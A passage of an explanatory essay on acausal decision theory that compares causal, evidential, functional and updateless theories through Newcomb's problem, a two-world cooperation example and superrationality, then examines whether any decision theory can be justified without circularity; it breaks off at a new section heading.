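# Justifying an acausal decision theory

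## Cooperation without causal contact, and the theories that disagree about it

Decision theory studies which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and desires. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Nearly everyone in the dispute over cooperation without causal contact accepts this rule, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

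Studying makes a student more likely to pass an exam because it helps cause the pass. But one event can also be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts an outcome in favour of an act only if the act helps to cause it. An acausal decision theory drops that restriction.

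For most choices, adopting an acausal decision theory makes no difference. It starts to matter when other agents reason as you do, since your choice is then evidence about theirs, even if no signal could ever pass between you. Some writers conclude that you should cooperate with similar agents in parts of the universe you can never affect.

### The two-world example

Suppose you and a counterpart, an agent whose reasoning resembles yours, live in worlds so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. Each of you can either give up 1 unit of what you value to do something in your own world that the other values at 3 units, or decline. You care about what happens in your counterpart's world, although you will never find out what did. So you lose 1 unit if you cooperate and gain 3 if your counterpart does.

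| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You refuse | 3 | 0 |

Refusing leaves you better off by 1 in either column. But if you both refuse for that reason, you each get 0, whereas you would each have gotten 2 if you had both cooperated. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let p be the probability that your counterpart cooperates given that you do, and q the probability that they cooperate given that you do not. If you both think alike, p is larger than q, for example p = 0.8 and q = 0.3.

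Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Write A for an act and S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the rest of the world, here the counterpart's cooperating or refusing:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ given A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

In the example, the expected value of cooperating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 and that of refusing is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so an EDT agent cooperates. In general, she compares 3p − 1 with 3q and cooperates whenever p − q exceeds 1/3. Because only this gap matters, her reason for cooperating has little to do with trust or gratitude. She refuses when p = 0.95 and q = 0.65 (1.85 against 1.95), although her counterpart will probably help her, and cooperates when p = 0.4 and q = 0 (0.2 against 0), although her counterpart probably will not.

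CDT recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probability of whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers have formulated it in several ways. In David Lewis's version of 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, the agent divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses" K₁, K₂ and so on, each a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her act:

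EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

CDT does not condition the probability of each hypothesis on the act. In the two-world example, the counterpart either cooperates whatever you do, with probability r, or refuses whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 3r − 1 and refusing is worth 3r, so refusing is better by exactly 1 for every value of r. A CDT agent can accept all the facts about correlation. As she becomes sure that she will refuse, her r falls towards 0.3 and the value she expects from refusing falls towards 0.9. She agrees that an observer who saw her cooperate would have better news about her counterpart, but she denies that this is a reason to cooperate. In the encyclopedia's terms, cooperating is auspicious (a sign of a good outcome) but not efficacious (a cause of one).

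The table alone cannot settle who is right, and a student's bad argument helps to explain why. She draws up two columns, "I will pass" and "I will fail", sees that in either one she has more fun if she does not study, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the columns as independent of the rows. Followers of CDT and EDT accuse each other of something like this mistake. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces their whole disagreement to what "independent" means. Followers of CDT require causal independence, which the columns of the two-world table have, so they consider the argument for refusing sound. Followers of EDT require probabilistic independence, which the columns lack when p is 0.8 and q is 0.3.

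### Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy

The disagreement began long before any proposal about distant worlds, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle in 1969 named after the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. Yesterday a reliable predictor guessed what you would do. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she guessed that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she guessed that you would take both. You know all this.

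In the textbook chapter's calculation, with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential expected utility of 950,000 and two-boxing has one of 51,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, reasoning that her choice can't change whether the money is already in the box and that taking both yields $1,000 more either way. This is the two-world example with different numbers. The cost is the $1,000 left behind, the benefit is the million, and the evidential condition becomes (p − q) × 1,000,000 > 1,000. The gap between p and q only has to exceed one thousandth, so an EDT agent would one-box even if the predictor were right just 50.1% of the time.

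Both answers can look obvious. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers have an argument, going back to Nozick, about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. You know this without hearing from her, and it is odd to act against advice that you know a better-informed friend would give.

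Lewis and others noticed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version whose payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem exactly. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and the twin's decision corresponds to the predictor's guess. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing.

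Two agents need not be exactly alike for EDT to recommend cooperation. In the textbook's variant, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves eight. If you are 80% confident that your partner will choose whatever you choose, the expected value of silence is −1 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −2.4, and that of confession is −5 × 0.8 = −4. An EDT agent therefore stays silent, while a CDT agent confesses.

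The other extreme is an exact copy of you, an atom-for-atom duplicate that decides deterministically in identical surroundings. In the two-world example, this sets p to 1 and q to 0, and it becomes impossible for one agent to cooperate while the other refuses. Many people who have no sympathy for one-boxing feel some pull toward cooperating here. The causal calculation stays the same, since you still cannot influence your copy, and refusing still beats cooperating by 1 whether the copy cooperates or refuses.

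Five decades of argument have produced no consensus. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers counted as answering the question favoured one box and 39% favoured two. The 48 decision theorists among them favoured two boxes, the causal answer, by 73% to 21%, so anyone who recommends acausal cooperation is asking people to side with a minority of the specialists.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

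One objection to EDT is that it also counts correlations that look irrelevant to choice. In the usual example, the smoking lesion, smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of the condition, so EDT on its simplest reading recommends abstaining, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. EDT's defenders answer that an agent who feels the urge already has this evidence, so acting on the urge tells her nothing more. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to keep the cooperation with the twin without recommending abstinence in the smoking case.

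An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the decision procedure she shares with her counterparts. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same arithmetic, and they would even if two civilisations with no common history had built the calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence" and distinguish it from coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green doesn't change the colour of the other.

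In the formulas for the three theories, V is the value of the outcome and E is an expectation. The "do" operation sets one variable, recalculates everything downstream of it in the agent's model of the world, and leaves the rest unchanged.

EDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V given Act = a)

CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V given do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V given do(output of my decision procedure = a))

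CDT and FDT agents both disregard some correlations when they imagine acting differently. A CDT agent imagines changing only her physical act and its effects, so her counterpart's choice stays the same. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of the decision procedure behind that act, so anything else that runs the procedure changes too.

What an FDT agent does in the two-world example therefore depends on where the probabilities come from, not just on their values. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that her counterpart runs the same procedure on the same problem, and that otherwise her counterpart cooperates with probability 0.6 for reasons unconnected with hers. Then p is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and q is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before, so the FDT agent gets the same 1.4 and 0.9 as the EDT agent and cooperates. Now suppose that the same two probabilities reflect a generous temperament, which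 some agents in both worlds have and which leads them to cooperate independently of their reasoning about the problem. The FDT agent holds the temperament fixed while she imagines different choices, as she does with the lesion. She finds that cooperating would only leave her 1 worse off, and refuses.

If a procedure outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would have happened if it had output "refuse" is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and that nobody yet knows how to work out from observation which things subjunctively depend on which. The dependence seems clear enough between exact copies, but nobody knows how to determine it for a counterpart who merely resembles you, and the theory's formula requires it as an input.

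Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out on the online forum LessWrong, changes the moment from which the agent evaluates her options. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best from the prior, before learning which situation she is in. A policy here is a complete mapping from possible observations to acts. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

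EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where each E is a possible history of the world, described as the running of a set of programs, and M is the probability of that history if the agent were to implement f. The agent finds the best f once, and afterwards simply looks up what it prescribes for the input she receives. Dai's original version chose separately for each input, and it could fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case: an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks either $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of her that saw the opposite result would have picked differently. Choosing input by input, she may settle on $10 because she expects the simulation to do so. Choosing a whole policy, she takes $20 under both results.

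In the plain two-world example, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so there are only two policies, cooperating and refusing. If the prior supports p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, a UDT agent cooperates by the same calculation as an EDT agent. The two can disagree when the agent learns something before choosing. Suppose a trustworthy messenger tells her that her counterpart refuses. An EDT agent's choice then gives her no further evidence about her counterpart, so she compares −1 for cooperating with 0 for refusing, and refuses. If every agent hears such a report and responds this way, their refusals make the reports true. A UDT agent instead evaluates the policy of cooperating whatever the messenger reports, using her beliefs from before the message. If her counterpart's policy correlates closely enough with hers, this policy can be the best one, partly because it makes a report of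 refusal unlikely.

An updateless agent will sometimes knowingly lose money. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, he asks you for $100. On heads, he gives you $10,000 if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. A UDT agent pays the $100 even after seeing tails, when she knows she won't get the $10,000, while CDT and EDT agents who have seen the coin land keep their money.

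The boundary between FDT and UDT is blurry because Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, as UDT does. The main remaining difference is how the theories treat dependence. For UDT, Dai leaned towards evidential-style conditioning, while FDT uses a graph.

### From superrationality to distant worlds

The idea that similar ways of thinking could take the place of an agreement appeared in print in the 1970s. It reached a large audience in June 1983 through a *Scientific American* column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, later reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Hofstadter had written to twenty friends and asked each to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. The reply would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each from their pairing and two defectors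 $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each person would collect $57 if everyone chose C but only $19 if everyone chose D.

Hofstadter argued that if reasoning dictates an answer at all, it dictates the same answer to every rational player, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both write 39. The rational players therefore all send C or all send D. Each gets $57 in the first case and $19 in the second, so each sends C. He called players "superrational" if they take into account that everyone in their group reasons this way, and he insisted that this involves no telepathy or backward causation. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes only her own belief about what the other child wrote.

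Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his friends defected and only six cooperated. Defectors earned $43 each and cooperators $15. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and defected because his choice would not affect anyone else's, which is the causal argument. Some of the cooperators had reasons that Hofstadter thought were wrong. One did not want a magazine to record him as a defector, and another had tossed a coin. These results do not refute Hofstadter's argument, which concerns players who all follow reason to its end, but they suggest that telling clever people they are alike does not make their choices correlated. An EDT agent in Hofstadter's game would cooperate only if 3p exceeded 1 + 4q. The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 barely meet that condition (2.4 against 2.2), and the correlation among his friends may well have been weaker.

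In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) accepts that the conditions for superrationality usually fail on Earth, because people have plenty of other evidence about how their neighbours will behave and their own choice adds little to it. He applies the argument to a setting where that evidence is missing. If the universe is vast or infinite, as several physical theories imply, it probably contains many agents beyond our reach, some of whom think about problems like this one much as we do.

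Oesterheld's model is a simpler game than Hofstadter's. Each of twenty participants can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. Universal cooperation yields $38 each and universal defection $5. An EDT agent cooperates if doing so raises the number of other cooperators she expects by more than 2.5. Oesterheld then measures payoffs by each agent's values instead of in dollars. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which she values at 1, or build a society full of art and science, which agents elsewhere value at 100. Another agent, who cares about art, lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of neglected misery, which she could relieve with little effort. If the two reason alike, each agent's decision to help the other's values gives her evidence that the other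 is helping hers.

The two-world example is simpler than Oesterheld's proposal, which does not require that the agents you help be able to help you. You benefit whichever values you are well placed to benefit, and you take this as evidence that other agents, perhaps quite different ones, are doing the same for yours. Oesterheld first called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Despite the word "evidential", he meant it to be neutral among the acausal theories, most of which support superrational cooperation in some form. It also needs factual premises about which other agents exist, what they want and how closely their choices track ours.

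Even if we grant those premises for now, someone could refuse to cooperate without making an arithmetic mistake. She could accept that p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, that her counterpart reasons as she does, and that they will both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. She objects that her choice won't change what her counterpart does, and she sees no reason to give up a payoff of 1 just for good news about it. What could a cooperator say to her without already assuming an acausal theory?

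## Why arguments for a decision theory risk going in a circle

The cooperator could start by defending her theory and leave the act for later. If she can show that an acausal theory is the right one to use, cooperating follows by arithmetic that the refuser already accepts. But her defence seems to need a decision theory too:

1. A decision theory is a rule for choosing means to one's ends.
2. Adopting a decision theory is itself a choice of means.
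3. Judging a choice of means takes a rule for choosing means.
4. So an agent who asks whether to adopt a theory must judge by that theory, judge by a rival, appeal to some further rule, or stop without one.

Suppose that before you decide whether to cooperate in the two-world example, you choose which decision theory to use, and your counterpart does the same. Adopting EDT will lead either of you to cooperate, and adopting CDT will lead either of you to refuse. If the probabilities are the same as before, the earlier calculations still apply, with "adopt EDT" in place of "cooperate" and "adopt CDT" in place of "refuse". EDT and CDT agents therefore each conclude that they should adopt the theory they already use, and the calculations don't help anyone who is undecided between the two.

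The other ways to justify a theory are not much better. A theory doesn't always favour itself (the philosopher Richard Pettigrew tests theories by whether they do), so in some situations CDT might tell an agent to adopt EDT. But her reason would then be only as good as CDT, the theory she is about to give up. If she appeals to a further rule, such as "use the theory whose followers end up richest", she needs a reason to trust that rule. And if she says that cooperating needs no further justification, someone who refuses to cooperate can say the same about refusing.

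### Acts, beliefs and methods

Premise 2 is about adopting a theory, but an agent may also have to justify a single act, such as cooperating today. She may have to justify her belief that EDT is the correct criterion of rightness, the standard an act must meet to be rational. Or she may have to justify using EDT as her decision procedure, the method by which she makes up her mind.

A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. Suppose you promised a friend that you would cooperate, and you would lose 2 units by breaking the promise. CDT now favours cooperating, since losing 1 unit is better than losing 2. The promise gives you a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't support any acausal theory. Or suppose a rich eccentric can tell who decides by EDT, and pays $1,000 to anyone who does so for a month. Even a causal theorist would agree that you have a reason to adopt the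 procedure, but the payment has no bearing on whether EDT is correct.

A good procedure can also lead to a bad act. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a paper about agents with limited time and computing power, describes someone booking a hotel for a conference. She takes the first room she finds that costs less than $150, lies within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with continental breakfast. This may be a sensible way to find a room, but it can lead her to book a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range when she has more reason to book an excellent $100 room six miles away. In the same way, someone could be sure that EDT is the correct criterion and still avoid using it as a procedure, perhaps because she can't estimate p and q well enough to trust her calculations.

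So even if adopting EDT is a good idea, we need a further principle to conclude that cooperating, which EDT recommends, is rational. Many theorists of bounded rationality follow Herbert Simon in accepting the principle that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that this principle blurs distinctions we need, and illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many highly intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Experiments suggest that they sense the risk of error, because they take longer and report less confidence than on a version without the tempting answer. They seem to be monitoring their own thinking properly, but their answer is still a mistake.

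Premise 2 doesn't apply to the belief that EDT is the correct criterion, because we normally ask whether a belief is true rather than choose it as a means to an end. A defender of EDT can therefore look for support in judgments about particular cases, although she then has to say where a chain of reasons may end. But many arguments for decision theories compare how well different agents do, and any such argument needs a rule for deciding which comparison matters. If that rule comes from the theory being defended, the argument is again circular.

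### Circular premises and circular rules

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises. For example, someone might argue that EDT is correct because it recommends rational acts, such as cooperating with distant counterparts, and that we know these acts are rational because EDT, the correct theory, recommends them. This argument would not persuade anyone who doubted that EDT is correct.

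An argument is rule-circular if it uses the rule it defends, even though it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise. For example, one might argue that you should adopt EDT because your expected utility conditional on adopting EDT is higher than your expected utility conditional on adopting CDT. A causal theorist can accept the premise, which is only a claim about probabilities and payoffs. He objects to the inference from a higher conditional expected utility to "you should", because that inference is EDT's own rule.

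An answer on the website AskPhilosophers gives an example from logic. Disjunctive syllogism is the rule that lets you infer B from "A or B" and "not A". You might defend it by supposing that both premises are true. Then either A is true or B is, and A isn't, so B must be. This reasoning itself applies disjunctive syllogism. It needs only that one application to be correct and doesn't use the rule's general validity as a premise, but if the application is incorrect, the defence proves nothing.

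### Deduction and induction have the same problem

Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue why it doesn't help to turn a rule into another premise. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. So Achilles asks him to grant that if all three statements are true, the conclusion must be true, and the list of premises grows without end.

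Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, concludes that being disposed to reason by a rule differs from believing that the rule is valid. The same distinction applies to decision theories. Convincing an agent that EDT is correct gives her a new belief, but she must still follow some rule to get from her beliefs to an act, however many beliefs about rules she adds.

Boghossian asks how anyone could be justified in believing that modus ponens, the inference from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", never leads from truths to a falsehood. He doubts that we can simply see this, because nobody has explained what kind of seeing it would be. Arguing from the truth table for "if" relies on modus ponens itself. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" are both true. By the table, if both are true, then q is true. Concluding from this that q is true is an instance of modus ponens. *The Fully Generalized and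 Strengthened Logocentric Predicament* (2022) presents the general dilemma that a deductive justification of deduction is circular and any other kind is insufficient.

The philosopher W. V. Quine hoped to support logic the way scientists support a theory, by how well our total system of beliefs fits experience. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, still find it shocking that experience could count against modus ponens. Boghossian had earlier objected that we would need modus ponens and other core principles to work out which system fits best. He also thinks we can't simply conclude that logic is unjustifiable, because we reach that conclusion by deduction, so if it were true we would have no justification for believing it.

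David Hume raised a similar problem about induction in the eighteenth century. When we reason inductively, we expect what we have not observed to resemble what we have. We can suppose without contradiction that it won't, so deduction can't establish that induction is reliable. And if we argue that induction will keep working because it has worked so far, we are using induction. Someone who expects the future to break past patterns could defend her method in the same way, by arguing that it will succeed next time because it has usually failed.

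### Can a rule ever support itself?

*Knowledge of Validity* lists Michael Dummett, Michael Friedman and Boghossian among the philosophers who accept some rule-circular arguments. Boghossian notes that a premise-circular argument can "prove" anything, but a rule-circular one can fail, because there may be no premises from which one application of the rule leads to the conclusion that the rule is valid.

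However, many absurd rules pass this test. One example is the rule that you may infer from any statement that all snow is white. Suppose some statement P is true. By the rule, all snow is white. So if P is true, all snow is white, and since P could have been any statement, the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. Boghossian's other example is "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented. You may infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so you can infer any statement from any other. People who already reason this way could use the tonk rules to justify the tonk rules.

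It's easy to invent a decision theory that recommends itself. A follower of alphabetical decision theory, for example, chooses the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Choosing among alphabetical, causal and evidential decision theory, she will pick the alphabetical one. She will also cooperate rather than refuse. It would not help her to say that justification has to end somewhere. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, grant that nobody can have a non-circular justification for every rule she uses, but they don't think this makes it satisfactory to simply stop at basic rules.

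Boghossian responds by restricting which rules may be used to support themselves. He proposes that you may rely on a rule without first defending it if following it helps give your words their meaning. Someone with no tendency to reason by modus ponens would not mean *if* by "if", and so could not ask whether modus ponens is valid. The rule about snow fails this condition because it is not part of what "all" means. The tonk rules fail because no truth table fits them, so "tonk" has no meaning for them to fix. On Boghossian's account, a rule that fixes a meaning must preserve truth, so no invalid rule qualifies. He admits that nobody yet has a definitive account of what makes a rule fix a meaning.

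EDT probably does not meet this condition. One-boxers and two-boxers seem to mean the same thing by "choose", "reason" and "better", which is why they can disagree. A defender of EDT might say that a person has ends only if she tends to take what she sees as the means to them. If so, a very general rule of taking means to ends might be one that we may follow without argument. But CDT and EDT agents both follow that rule. They disagree about whether an act that is only good news about a counterpart counts as a means, which the rule leaves open.

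Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, defends a related kind of argument without relying on meaning. To show that perception is reliable, I could collect many perceptual beliefs and check how many are true. For example, you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look and see it. If 97% of the beliefs pass, I conclude that perception is reliable. That conclusion is not among my premises, but I had to use perception to check them. Alston calls this "epistemic circularity" and thinks it plausible that memory, induction and deduction are in the same position as perception.

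Alston's defence is that you can have justified perceptual beliefs without first justifying your trust in perception. It may be enough that something looks a certain way to you and that you have no overriding reason to doubt it. If you also needed a justified belief that such appearances are reliable, Alston asks why you wouldn't need another justified belief about that enlarged set of conditions, and so on without end. So the premises can be justified first and pass their justification to the conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many current accounts of knowledge and justification allow this.

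Alston's defence shows only that, if perceptual beliefs already have some justification of their own, circularity doesn't prevent the argument from working. A crystal-ball gazer could make the same conditional claim about crystal balls. Alston also accepts that such an argument can't convince someone who doesn't trust perception even in practice, because that person would reject its premises. It can only bring someone who already relies on perception to believe explicitly that perception is reliable. If that person insists on justifying every premise, and then every premise of that justification, she soon has to assume the conclusion.

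An EDT agent could perhaps claim a right to choose by EDT until she meets an overriding reason not to, but then a CDT agent could claim the same right for CDT. This problem rarely arises for perception, because hardly anyone relies on a competing source that contradicts it. Alston has also appealed to practical rationality to assess our sources of belief from outside, but *Circularity and Stability* argues that this attempt fails. Even if it succeeded, it could hardly help us choose between CDT and EDT, because the dispute between them is about what practical rationality requires.

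Boghossian concludes that we can have a real justification that cannot persuade a sceptic, and he calls the reasons in such cases "non-suasive". This limitation matters little in logic, where almost nobody sincerely doubts modus ponens. But people do doubt EDT, and most of the decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey side with them about Newcomb's problem. A rule-circular argument might reassure an EDT agent who wants to know whether her own practice is coherent, but it gives someone who refuses to cooperate no reason to change their mind.

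### Deciding how to decide

An agent who appeals to a further rule faces a regress. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* illustrates this with the problem of how much to save for retirement this year (D₀). You could also choose how to deliberate about D₀, such as by a quick rule of thumb or a long calculation, which gives an enlarged problem (D₁). You could then deliberate about which way of deliberating to use (D₂), and the series has no obvious end.

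Some theorists take the agent's real problem to be the limit of the series. But each new problem takes much more effort to solve than the last and brings less benefit, so the limit seems unlikely to be a problem that any actual person faces. The limit problem may also have no solution. In a model by Philippe Mongin, it has one only if the agent's way of deliberating produces the same act whatever the facts are, which would usually be irrational because it ignores evidence.

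The philosopher Hanti Lin proposed an answer in 2014 that doesn't need the whole series. Deliberation has to stop after finitely many steps, and an agent is justified in stopping once further deliberation no longer obviously dominates one of her available acts. One option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and sometimes better. If an adviser charges $50 and could improve your savings plan by at most $20, you can pick a plan without first working out a general theory of when to consult advisers.

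This explains how a person can act rationally without settling the higher questions, but it does much less to show which decision theory she should use when she stops deliberating. An EDT agent and a CDT agent may each meet Lin's condition by reaching a point where more thought is not obviously worthwhile, and they will then act differently in the two-world example. They may even disagree about dominance, because refusing dominates cooperating only if you treat the columns of the table as independent of your choice. A parallel regress arises for agents who are uncertain which theory is right. *Should You Look Before You Leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, considers letting that regress end where the agent's conscious uncertainty ends, but doubts that this is any better than an unguided leap of faith.

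### Counterfactuals that presuppose counterfactuals

All of these comparisons assume that we can say what would happen if an agent used a different theory. Claims about what would happen if things were different are counterfactuals, and Chris Leong has argued on LessWrong that they are circular too. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he treats them as tools that people construct for a purpose, though evolution has shaped how we construct them. To find out whether a tool suits its purpose, we ask what would happen if we used it and what would happen if we used something else, which are counterfactual questions. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective, and *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* restates this conclusion.

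In the two-world example with an exact copy, suppose Ann treats all four cells of the table as possible, so she finds refusing better by 1. Beth considers only the two cells in which she and her copy act alike, so she finds cooperating better, by 2 to 0. Each then considers whether to switch to the other's way of imagining alternatives. Ann imagines switching while her copy's choice stays the same, and expects to lose 1. Beth imagines her copy switching with her, and expects her payoff to fall from 2 to 0. Each decides to keep her own method, but she uses that same method to make the decision.

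Leong admits that he did not know how to reason well inside such a circle. We can judge ways of handling it only from within some outlook, so that judgment is circular too. *I think there is “machinery that underlies counterfactual reasoning”* includes the objection that Leong is looking for the answer in the wrong place. On this view, decision theory determines which counterfactuals make sense for decisions, so we should settle the question by discussing decision theory explicitly. That may be right, but if we need a decision theory to choose our counterfactuals, we cannot also treat those counterfactuals as neutral evidence for the theory.

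*Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* looks for a check that does not depend on anyone's imagination. It argues that we made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many slightly different organisms whose actual fates depend on real causes, so selection for achieving certain consequences will favour agents who reason causally. This may well explain why causal reasoning comes so naturally to us, but it is weak evidence about distant counterparts, because selection works only through causes. What a counterpart does for your values in a place that you can never affect, and that can never affect you, makes no difference to how many descendants you leave. If cooperating uses up resources that you could have used for your offspring, selection will favour refusing, whether or not refusing is rational.

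## The argument from success

People who defend acausal theories usually measure success by wealth, though leaving many descendants is another kind of success. One-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so they like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make an argument out of this taunt. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

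1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces a Newcomb problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. The same reasoning applies to the two-world example, where cooperators average 1.4 and refusers 0.9, and a refuser can work this out as easily as a cooperator. The argument would be valuable if it worked, because it seems to start from a premise both sides accept. A CDT agent can agree that she would like to end up with more of what she values without accepting EDT's formula.

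### Riches reserved for the irrational

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million. When they chose, the opaque box was already empty. The predictor had set the money aside for people she expected to choose irrationally, so it is no surprise that irrational people got it.

Lewis hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, but he reluctantly concluded that one-boxers don't have to. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If one-boxing is irrational by that standard, then it becomes a sign of the million, which makes it rational. The same holds for two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two equally, she never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the two are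 not equal. Her plan is therefore impossible. A CDT agent can expect to see the choice she considers irrational richly rewarded, but an EDT agent never can. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers may consistently deny that one-boxers' riches prove anything and one-boxers may consistently insist that they do.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks two-boxers should not excuse their smaller winnings by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people for one-boxing, whatever theory leads them to it. If two-boxing is rational, then rational people end up poorer in this problem, and two-boxers should accept that.

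Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, explains why two-boxers might be comfortable accepting that one-boxers tend to end up richer. In his variant, Bluecomb, a reliable observer looked at you yesterday and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judged that your eyes were blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. But Blue would have made $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done any better. Blue is rich because of the opportunities he has, in spite of the decisions he makes. Wells thinks the same is true of one-boxers. Suppose the predictor works from a brain scan and leaves the million for people with a certain neural property, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. The property then explains who gets rich, just as eye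 colour does in Bluecomb. Schwarz says that this sort of reply is standard among two-boxers in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's defence of EDT.

An evidentialist can object to the comparison. Blue knows the colour of his own eyes, so his choice gives him no new evidence about the box, and under EDT he should take both. But someone facing Newcomb's problem does not know whether she has the neural property, and her choice is evidence about it.

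Some philosophers conclude that the argument can only end in deadlock. They think both sides could accept that comparing people's winnings is a fair test of whether they chose rationally only if their circumstances were the same, apart from their choices and whatever their choices made a difference to. This rules out comparing Blue with Green. Whether it also rules out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers depends on what "making a difference" means. The comparison is fair if providing evidence is enough, but unfair if making a difference means causing, because the opaque boxes had different contents and nobody's choice caused that. So anyone who wants to use the winnings against CDT must first reject the causal reading, which amounts to rejecting CDT. A refuser in the two-world example can likewise say that cooperators were lucky in their counterparts, and a cooperator will answer that her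 choice is evidence of this kind of luck.

### Cases in which EDT agents end up poorer

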